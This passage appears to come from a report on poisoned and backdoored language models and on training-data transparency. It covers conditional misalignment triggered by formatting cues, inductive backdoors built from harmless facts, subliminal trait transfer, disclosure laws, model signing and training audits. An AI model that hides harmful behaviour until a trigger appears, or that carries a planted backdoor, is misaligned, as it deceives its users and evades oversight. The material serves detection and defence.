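Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)
```

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β measures how readily harm spreads, and for a given pair of subjects it was roughly the same in different families of models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Changing which layers were trained altered the slope itself. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when the team trained only the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. With α at −1, for example, a model that is harmful on 84% of medical questions would be harmful on 36% of do-it-yourself questions in the first case and 26% in the second. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were much rougher, and for unsafe advice they explained a median of 67% of the variation.

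Harm can also stay hidden until a question resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When asked to format its answers as Python code, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time. A tester who collected 20 answers without that formatting request would have at least a 92% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

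The cue does not have to involve code. The same team trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Even the innocent-reason control, GPT-4.1 trained on code that users had requested for teaching, became harmful when a question mentioned an educational purpose.

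Wang's team found that harm appeared on standard questions only when at least a quarter of the health examples, or three quarters of the code examples, were bad. But the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%. Dubiński's team found harmful answers at 5% insecure code when they used the Python format, which suggests that the feature's increased activity was an early sign of a real problem. Diluting bad examples, which happens in any large training set whether or not someone plans it, may therefore hide the damage.

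Repair has the same weakness, because a quick return to good scores doesn't prove that a model has been fixed. Wang's team found that about 120 examples of secure code returned the altered GPT-4o to nearly normal scores. Dubiński's team trained their models on 10,000 helpful conversations but could still bring out harmful answers with code-related prompts. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a Qwen model recover after only 40 good examples, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They tested only this one model, which was trained mainly on financial advice.

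A harmful answer on a subject unrelated to any suspicious one is therefore a strong reason to investigate, while harmless answers to general questions are much weaker evidence that a model is safe. A harmful answer does not show who is responsible, since a hospital could get the same result by fine-tuning its own model on careless, machine-written advice. Model-written examples may be a larger risk than human-written ones. Vetter's team could not reliably cause the effect with human-written web pages about villains and domination, but did cause it with question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same material.

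### Backdoors from harmless examples

In all these experiments, at least some of the training examples were bad, and a careful reader might have spotted them. Training can also go wrong when no example is false or dangerous. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. The bird names together fitted a speaker from another era, and the model's answers on other subjects changed to match.

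Harmless facts can also lead a model to adopt a dangerous character. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B innocuous biographical facts about Adolf Hitler in question-and-answer form (*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). The model identified itself as Hitler half the time after about six facts, and consistently after about ten. Its score for safe answers to unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The facts were only in the prompt, so the weights stayed the same and the effect would end with the conversation. Betley's team had earlier produced such shifts through fine-tuning, whose effects last beyond a single conversation.

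The same method can produce a backdoor. Berczi's team mixed facts that carried a tag with untagged examples of a normal assistant, and the model took on the persona only when the tag was present. Vetter and colleagues cite Betley's team for "inductive backdoors", which arise through this kind of generalisation. Unlike the kind of backdoor that Souly's team planted, an inductive backdoor doesn't need documents that show the bad behaviour after the trigger, so a content filter that judges examples one at a time has nothing to remove. Finding the backdoor in the data would require looking at what the examples have in common.

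### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A model can pick up a trait from training data that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it step by step. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically names the cat. The transfer was reliable with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models.

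Betley's team had similarly used number sequences to pass malice from one model to another. They told a model to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and trained GPT-4o on 14,927 of the results. GPT-4o then gave harmful answers, especially when questions had the same format as the training data. Subliminal learning doesn't depend on numbers with bad associations, but these sequences often contained them, such as 666, so a filter might have caught some of them.

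The signal seems to lie in small statistical preferences. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier researchers traced it to a few "divergence tokens", the rare points where teacher models with different traits would have chosen different numbers. Hiding those points from the student model mostly stops the transfer. Other experiments have passed on backdoors as well as preferences in this way.

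Transfer fails in several situations:

- **The signal is disturbed.** *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys it.
- **The trait is hard to induce.** *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a trait does not transfer if adding the corresponding pattern to the model's internal activity fails to bring it out.
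- **The models differ.** The same paper trained a Qwen model on number lists from OLMo, an open model from another developer. The student named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. In the other direction, the largest rise among three animals was 1.3 percentage points.

Researchers disagree about whether teacher and student must share starting weights. Cloud's team argued that if the two began as the same model, learning to imitate the teacher's output moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* also argues that a shared start is necessary. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and designs, sometimes in one direction only. It used base models, whereas the failed OLMo and Qwen tests used chat models,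 which may explain the conflict. It also found transfer without LoRA adapters, contrary to the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A failed transfer is therefore good evidence only about the models and trait tested.

A tester who knows the teacher model's trait might still check the student for the wrong one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), each teacher had one of 30 favourite colours, and some students picked up a similar colour more strongly than the teacher's own.

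This matters outside the laboratory because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. A company could read every line of such a dataset, find only numbers, and still pass on a trait from a tampered teacher to its own model. The company would learn more from a record of which model generated the data and whether that model belongs to the same family as its own. If no record exists, examining the student model may reveal the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identified acquired traits from changes in the student's adapter, without access to the training data.

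## What public disclosure of training shows and what it leaves out

A developer could publish many things about training, including which model generated a dataset. People who want more disclosure argue that it would let outsiders look for skew, trace a bad answer to its source, repeat the training, and hold the developer to what it said. How much of this outsiders can do depends on how much the developer publishes, which ranges from a few sentences to the entire training text.

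### From model cards to searchable data

Most commercial models come with a model card, a short document describing the model's purpose, test results and limitations. The passage on training data may be only a few lines long. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future compared the information OpenAI published about GPT-5, Google about Gemini 3 and Mistral about its new models against the detail that EU law requires, and found that all three fell far short.

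Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, checked the documentation of 39 models against 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act, on behalf of German public offices that have to choose a model. Scores ranged from 18 to 38 out of a possible 42 and averaged 26.9. Developers earned 97% of the available points for describing a model's architecture, but only 48.4% for describing its training and data. Someone worried about poisoning would most want to know how developers selected their training data and what measures they took against unsuitable data. The researchers found nothing on such measures for about half of the models, and only seven models came with a full account of data selection.

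The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies rather than models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), gave 13 companies an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in May 2024. The two editions differ in their questions and in the companies they cover, which probably explains part of the fall. xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that neither shares any information about the data behind its models.

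On questions about what goes into building a model, such as data and computing, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This may be because business customers can ask for the information before they sign a contract.

A few developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, releases its OLMo models with the training text, the code and saved copies from intermediate stages of training. In 2025 it added OLMoTrace, a tool that takes a model's answer and finds the training documents that contain the same words. The largest OLMo model at the time had about 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, far too many to scan for every question. The tool therefore uses an index that sorts every position in the text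 by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts its entries. Looking up a phrase means halving the sorted list again and again:

```
log₂(4.6 trillion) ≈ 42 halvings
```

For each token in the answer, the tool finds the longest stretch of text that starts there and appears word for word in the training data. It then drops the common stretches, which would match almost anywhere, and shows documents that contain the unusual ones. A match shows that those words were in the training data, but the model may not have got its answer from that document.

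### What two laws require

Two laws now require a training-data summary, something between a model card and full openness. One is California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026. Anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, even for free, must post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The law covers systems released since January 2022, and it also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model (Morrison Foerster, *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, 2026).

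The law lists twelve topics, which Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out. Developers must describe:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serves the system's purpose, the types of data and the rough number of data points;
- whether the data includes material under copyright or other intellectual property rights, personal information, or aggregate consumer information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it;
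- when the developer collected the data and first used it, what cleaning or processing it did, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated.

AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. The state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair competition.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content on an official template. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary is meant to make training data more transparent and help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights, but it doesn't list finding planted text as an aim.

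The template is a six-page form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its three parts: general information, a list of data sources by type, and data processing, which covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. A provider that crawled websites itself is expected to list the top 10% of those domains by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer.

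The duty to publish a summary of training data has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. It also covers open-weight models. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) adds that someone who significantly modifies a model reports only the data used for the modification, and that providers who keep training a model must update its summary every six months, or sooner after a material change.

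Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### How developers have complied

The threat of fines seems to have led companies to publish summaries, though not detailed ones. In January 2026 Blankvoort's team searched for every summary under the EU rules and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August, five days after fines became possible, the team's research group, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*,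 now lists 80 summaries and 46 models whose summaries appear to be missing.

The group grades each summary against up to 242 checks. The transparency grade reflects how clear and complete the information is, and the usefulness grade reflects whether a reader could act on it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
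| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Small teams with open models have disclosed their training better than the richest companies, so effort and cost can't be the main obstacle. The Claude Opus 5 summary is typical of those in the middle of the table. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says Anthropic described its crawlers properly, but the only dataset the summary names is Common Crawl. In August the lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not give the version, so nobody could look up which pages they had taken.

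The graders check whether the fields are complete, clear and consistent, but without the training data they can't check whether the entries are true. Bria AI's summary earned high marks partly because the company trained its image model only on licensed data, and the template requires relatively little information about such data.

In late August 2026 the Commission's AI Office used its new powers for the first time, sending formal requests for information to AI companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 of the recipients had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks about complying. At the start of August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which the Dublin group could find a summary. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek now have them too. The requests may have prompted this, but the Commission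 has not named the recipients.

Thousands of people publish modified models on Hugging Face. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined the 1,394 model cards there that referred to the AI Act by early September. In 1,128 of them, about four in five, the reference briefly stated who is responsible for complying, with nothing on how. Some publishers may comply without mentioning the Act, so the count doesn't measure compliance.

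The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they follow the rules. Dalerci and colleagues compared the 18 models in their study whose developers had signed it with the 21 whose developers had not. Signatories averaged 27.6 points out of 42, and the others averaged 26.3. Signatories did worse on training and data, with 45.1% of the available points against 51.2%. Their small overall lead came almost entirely from documenting intended uses, which companies that sell access to a model have to do anyway.

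This is weak evidence about the effect of signing, because four companies made all 18 of the signatories' models, and several of those models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, came out before the code existed. There is also little reason to expect signing to improve public documents. The code's transparency chapter provides a documentation form, but the Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* points out that signatories do not have to publish what they write on it.

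### What outsiders can do with the information

Outsiders have used open training data to find skew. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues could search open datasets for Chinese state-media text, but could only infer its presence in the training data of commercial models. OpenAI's California summary would not have helped them because it groups data into broad sources, such as public material and data from partnerships. A list of crawled domains would help more, since it might well include a large state news site, but it would not show which other sites had reprinted state-media articles.

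Tracing a single answer to its source requires the training data. When Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a file to an Alibaba server in Beijing, the main question was whether the model had picked up the habit in training exercises. If Alibaba published its training data as the Allen Institute does, anyone could search for the server's address, see which examples contained it and judge whether they looked like routine file storage. The search could provide evidence for the innocent explanation, which is currently only plausible, but it would not rule out a deliberate channel.

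Tracing an answer to its source by matching words fails when a model generalises. After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the model suggested hiring a hitman. A search for the words of that reply would have turned up old crime stories and missed the code that caused it.

Researchers repeat part of a model's training more often than all of it. Souly's team could plant examples halfway through Pythia's pretraining because its developers had published saved copies from that stage. Few outsiders could afford to repeat a leading model's whole training run. A full repeat would also not prove that the published weights came from the published data, because the new weights would differ slightly from the original ones even if the developer had disclosed the data accurately. Tanveer's two copies of GPT-2 differed from each other in this way.

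People can hold a company to a statement about training only if the statement could turn out to be false. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments to train Claude. Anthropic's EU summaries don't name the sites it crawled, so they can't be used to confirm or refute the allegation. The Dublin group also quotes the wording "may use" from Microsoft's description of how it filters illegal content, which would be accurate even if the company had filtered nothing.

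An omission from a public summary can still be useful to a regulator. In the section on how the provider handled illegal content, xAI's summary for Grok listed no measures for removing child sexual abuse material. Readers can't tell whether xAI took no such measures or failed to list them, but the AI Office can demand an answer.

### A test: 250 planted documents and a changed prompt

Suppose the developer of Souly's largest model had filled in both legal summaries honestly and completely. The 250 planted documents came to 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion. If the developer gave the size of its dataset to the nearest billion tokens, which is more precise than either law demands, the planted text would be

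```
1,000,000,000 / 420,000 ≈ 2,400 times smaller than the rounding unit
```

The developer would list its sources as "Common Crawl" or "publicly available websites". An attacker who hid the documents in the comment sections of 250 ordinary sites would add about 1,700 tokens to each, too few to change which sites appear on the list of largest domains. The developer would be reporting in good faith, because it wouldn't know the documents were there.

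A complete summary would help somewhat after the event. If users discovered the trigger phrase, and the summary gave the exact version of Common Crawl, an investigator could download that version and search its billions of pages for the phrase. With a searchable dataset like OLMo's, a search would return every document containing the phrase in seconds. Both searches require knowing the phrase, and even then they would fail to expose some backdoors, such as inductive ones, whose training data contains only harmless facts.

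A system prompt is not training data, so neither law covers it. California's law does require a new summary when an update materially changes how a system works, and a rewritten prompt could arguably count, but the new summary would describe the same datasets as the old one. The faulty Grok update of July 2025 was live for 16 hours, so a six-monthly update would have been too slow even if the rules covered prompts. xAI published its prompts voluntarily, which goes further than either law requires.

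The summaries also do not reveal tampering with a downloaded copy, because someone who edits weights directly, as Liu's team did with DeepSeek Flash, does no further training and has no new training data to report. A person who planted a backdoor on purpose would be unlikely to disclose it publicly. A digital signature would confirm who published the summary, but not that it was true.

| Change to a model | California summary | EU summary, completed as the template asks | Fully open, searchable data |
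|---|---|---|---|
| 250 planted documents | Not shown | Not shown | Found by anyone who has the trigger phrase |
| Heavy use of one government's media | At most a broad source category | Partly shown, if its sites are among the largest crawled | Found by searching and counting |
| Weights edited in a downloaded copy | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Changed system prompt | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

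### The decisions behind a dataset

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a perfect list of sources wouldn't explain why the developer included them or whose interests the choice served. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, and outsiders don't know how the crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Orr adds that developers build datasets through improvised, repeated decisions and afterwards document them as a tidy sequence, so readers never learn that the developers could have decided differently.

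The filters in Graf's experiment discarded most pages with comments, and so removed much of what members of the public write online. Under the California law, a developer could truthfully describe this step as "we removed low-quality text". That description would leave out the thresholds someone chose, and different thresholds would have meant the model learned from different people's writing.

The same problem affects disclosure about the later stages of training. A summary could truthfully state that OpenAI trains on user feedback without revealing the thumbs-up reward that preceded GPT-4o's flattery.

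Orr's argument is stronger for skew than for tampering, because a developer has no reasons to give for 250 documents it never chose. Published reasons can also be unreliable, since a company can write a respectable explanation after the fact. Emails, meeting notes and change logs from the time would be better evidence, but companies are unlikely to publish them.

### Trade secrets, lawsuits and attackers

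Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret. xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block AB 2013, arguing that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. It also argues that the law is too vague, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and takes its property without compensation by forcing it to disclose trade secrets.

In early March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's disclosure law while xAI's challenge to it continues. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets too general, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. He treated the summaries the law requires as probably commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than other speech. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would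 require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges seemed sceptical of the company and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also pressed the state's lawyers on where its power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Its ruling will settle only whether California can enforce the law against xAI in the meantime, and the constitutional questions will remain open.

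Mondaq observes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their California summaries without apparent difficulty. Those summaries were very general, which suggests that vague summaries give away no secrets, as xAI fears, but is little evidence about whether detailed ones would. California defends the law by arguing that it requires only high-level descriptions. If that argument wins, companies will still have to publish summaries, but these will be of little use for checking a model.

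Developers also have reason to fear that disclosure will lead to lawsuits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case brought by GEMA, the German music-rights society, against OpenAI. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that song lyrics an OpenAI model had memorised and reproduced were infringing copies. A developer that publishes its sources gives potential claimants a list to search. The usual reply is that the EU summary is meant to help rights holders enforce the law. Secrecy may also protect a developer less than it hopes, because rights holders can use a model's reproduction of a song as evidence. A company that keeps its summary vague for fear of copyright claims also withholds information that others need to look for skew.

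Disclosure could also help attackers. Graf's team could calculate how many planted comments would reach a training set because Dolma 3's filters are public, and an attacker could do the same. A list of crawled sites would show where to post. The risk is real but probably small at the level of detail in the EU template, because Common Crawl is already public and an attacker can scatter text widely without knowing exactly which pages a developer will keep.

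Openness has also helped defenders. Carlini's team could find the expired domains in image datasets, and warn the maintainers, only because the lists of addresses were public. A sensible compromise might be to publish sources and versions but keep the exact filter settings private, since attackers need those most.

### Confidential inspection

Inspectors who work under confidentiality can see what a company won't publish, including the records Orr has in mind. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first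 phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Such access has already allowed METR to correct a public statement. METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August and concluded that the report understated how much the company's progress had accelerated. Few outsiders could have established this from published material. In METR's November 2026 assessment, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

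For biased and tampered models, inspection would be most useful for establishing intent. An inspector could read the instructions given to raters, or check xAI's logs to see who changed Grok's prompt and when. No training-data summary would cover either. An inspector looking for 250 planted documents would have the data but wouldn't know the trigger. METR's November assessment covered the pace of research at Anthropic, so it doesn't show how well embedded staff would examine training data.

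The arrangements also depend on the companies' consent. A developer that admits inspectors voluntarily can choose them and limit what they examine. METR's presence at both companies also suggests that few candidates are qualified. In the EU, the Commission has compulsory powers to demand documents from a provider under Article 91 of the AI Act, with fines for incorrect or misleading answers, and to evaluate the model itself under Article 92. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the EU code also requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors.

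National laws limit disclosure and inspection across borders. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to store personal information and "important data" in the country and to get government approval before sending it abroad. American rules can block foreign access to AI technology. A foreign inspector looking for the origin of the Beijing upload in Alibaba's training environments would need the company's cooperation and possibly the Chinese government's.

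## Proving where a model came from

Disclosure and inspection both require the public to trust what someone else reports. Users can check some things themselves, such as whether a model file has changed and who published it. Claims about how a developer trained a model are much harder to check.

### Fingerprints, signatures and public logs

The simplest check uses a hash, a file fingerprint that changes if anything in the file does. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. A user hashes the downloaded file and compares the result with the hash the publisher posted. If the two match, the file is almost certainly identical to the publisher's, because nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. A mismatch doesn't show how much changed, because one altered weight and a completely different model both produce an unrelated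 hash.

A hash on a web page is only as trustworthy as the page, because someone who can replace the model there can usually replace the hash too. A digital signature avoids this problem. The publisher signs the hash with a private key and gives out a mathematically linked public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact hash.

A model is a folder of files, so a publisher has to sign all of them together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The signing program hashes each file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the list:

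```
manifest  = (file 1, hash 1), (file 2, hash 2), ...
signature = Sign(private key, manifest)
```

The signature goes in a separate file, so the model doesn't change. A user's program first checks the signature on the manifest, which lists the files' hashes, then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, explains that signing the parts of a model separately would let them get out of sync. It also suggests hashing very large files in portions to save time.

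The private key is the weak point, since a thief who obtains it can sign malicious files that pass every check. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids keys that last for years. The publisher logs in with an ordinary account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a signing key to that account. According to *Sentry* (2025), the program then signs the hash, and Sigstore records the signature and the signer's identity in a public log. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* says the log is named Rekor and anyone can check a signature against it. Sigstore can't stop a thief who takes over the publisher's account from signing files, but the false signature appears in the log, where the publisher can spot it if someone there is watching.

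Anyone can sign a tampered model with their own account and produce a valid signature, so users have to know whose signature to expect. In IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its Granite models, users enter a particular IBM email address and IBM's login service, and the check fails if someone else signed the model.

### Build records and bills of materials

A signature on a file doesn't show how the publisher made it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the software industry, adds a build record. The system that produces a file records the file's hash, the inputs, the instructions it followed and its own identity, then signs the record. At SLSA's lowest level, a developer only has to supply a record. At the higher levels, a hosted build service has to produce and sign it, and the developer's scripts must not be able to alter it. If an employee swapped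 the file after the build, the new file would then not match the record.

Build records work well for ordinary software because a build takes minutes and a sceptic can repeat it to check the record. For a model, they suit short steps such as converting a file to another format. A training run of several weeks can have a build record too, but almost nobody could afford to repeat the run to find out whether the record is false.

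An AI bill of materials records more about a model but gives weaker proof. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026), which is in English despite its title, lists 50 entries in seven groups. The entries for each model include its producer, hash and lineage (the earlier model it was fine-tuned or copied from). Those for each dataset include its hash, its sources, and how people collected and labelled the material. The bill's author need not be the model's producer, and should enter "unknown" for the hash if they don't have the file.

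| Record | What goes in | What a check returns | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | One file | Match or no match | The file is the one the publisher hashed |
| Signature | The manifest and a private key | Valid or invalid, for a named signer | That signer approved these exact files |
| Public log | The signature, the signer's identity and the time | An entry or none | The signing happened openly, at that time |
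| Build record | Hashes of inputs and output, instructions, builder's identity | The record, if its signature is valid | The named builder stands by this account of the process |
| Bill of materials | Names, versions, hashes, origins | The list and its author | The author made these statements |

The last two rows contain claims that could be false even when the signature is valid. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that the two main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage without cryptographic proof of it. A user can compare the hashes in a bill with real files, but has to trust its description of the training data. The G7 group says a bill isn't sufficient alone and should feed tools such as vulnerability scanners. A bill is probably most useful after an incident. If someone finds a backdoor in a base model, an organisation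 with good records can look up which of its products use that model.

### Checking a fine-tuned download

Suppose a hospital downloads a model from a small company to draft discharge letters. The download contains the weights of a well-known open model, the company's adapter, a tokenizer, a chat template, a signature and a bill of materials.

The hospital's program first checks that the files are intact by hashing each one and comparing the result with the manifest. If a weight file doesn't match, the download may be damaged. If a second download gives the same wrong hash, the file on the site has probably changed.

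The program reads the identity of the folder's signer from the signature. The hospital should already have the company's signing identity from another source, such as the contract, because a fake download page could list a fake identity.

The bill of materials names the base model and gives its hash. If the original developer signed the base weights, the hospital can check them against that signature instead of relying on the bill of materials. The hospital has only the company's own signature for the adapter.

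That check works only because the company kept the adapter separate from the base model. Merging them would have created a new file that matches nothing the original developer signed. If the company supplied the adapter and the exact settings, the hospital could still confirm the merge by repeating it, which should produce the same file. NCSC New Zealand recommends this approach, known as a reproducible build, in which a publisher releases the components and instructions so that users can make the final model themselves. Quantised copies have the same mismatch with the signed original, which is the subject of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

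The signature covers the chat template only if the template is in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights or the packaged programs and treat templates as code that others may edit later. An attacker can then change the template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole folder and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent this, but the paper finds that open platforms rarely do so. The hospital should check that the manifest lists the template and every other file in the folder, because the software might load an added template instead of the original. A signature on a GGUF file covers both the template and the weights, though the signer is often the volunteer who converted the model.

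CoSAI advises checking a model after download and again just before a program loads it from disk. The second check would catch a template that someone rewrote after installation, but not a change to the weights in memory.

A model poisoned before the company signed it would still pass all of these checks, whether someone planted text in the training examples or an employee altered the adapter. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. This would reveal changes made between the two signings, but not earlier ones.

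### Committing to a dataset

To extend the checks back into training, a developer has to commit to a fixed record of its training data before anyone asks. It can do this without publishing the data by building a Merkle tree. It hashes every document, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until a single value, the root, remains. If the developer adds, removes or edits a document after publishing the root, the new root won't match the published one.

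The developer can also prove that one document was in the dataset by revealing it along with one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For a billion documents, that takes

```
log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 30 hashes × 32 bytes ≈ 1 kilobyte
```

An inspector who later obtained the full dataset under a confidentiality agreement could use the root to confirm that it was the one the developer committed to. The root doesn't show whether the developer trained the model on that data, or used other data as well.

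### Re-running parts of the training

Repeating the training is the obvious way to check where a model came from, but it would cost as much as the original training. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed repeating only some of the steps between checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, built on such ideas with a method they call proof-of-training-data. The developer gives an auditor the data, code and checkpoints, and the auditor tests whether they are consistent with one another.

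The method first removes the developer's freedom to choose a convenient starting point. Training begins from random weights and takes the data in random order, both generated from a number called a seed. Under this scheme the developer has to compute the seed from the data:

```
seed = H( H(document 1), H(document 2), ..., H(document n), r )
```

*H* is the hash function and *r* is a short random number, which lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. Without this rule, a dishonest developer could search for an innocent dataset, or an ordering of one, that appeared to lead to the same final weights. The rule prevents this because changing a single character of the data changes the starting weights and the data order, so the old checkpoints no longer match.

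The auditor then tests the checkpoints using a quirk of training. A model predicts text slightly better just after it has trained on it, so the auditor calculates

```
memorisation = average error on held-out text − error on the training text
```

for a sample of the data. The value should peak at the checkpoint immediately after the model saw the text. A developer who had invented the checkpoints would not produce that peak.

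Where something looks wrong, the auditor repeats the training between two checkpoints and compares the results:

```
reproduction error = distance between the two end points
                     / average distance the two runs moved
```

The distances are between sets of weights. Hardware rounding makes even honest runs differ slightly, so the auditor has to allow a margin.

Checking the seed and sampling 1% of the data took about 1.3% of the computing used in the original training. The main test was on GPT-2, with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints. Re-running one segment between checkpoints would add about 5.6% of the original computing. The memorisation pattern also appeared in Pythia models of up to 1 billion weights and was clearer in the larger ones, which is encouraging, but today's leading models are far larger than any of these.

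In one test, the researchers secretly added computer code equal to 5% of one segment's data. The memorisation check missed it, because an auditor can't test text that nobody has declared. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and a re-run failed to reproduce them. Choi's team warn that a developer who added a modest amount of data to a few segments could escape detection, and that the method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

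Random checks have the same weakness. If a developer has faked a share *f* of the segments and the auditor re-runs *k* of them at random, then roughly

```
P(at least one fake segment is checked) = 1 − (1 − f)^k
```

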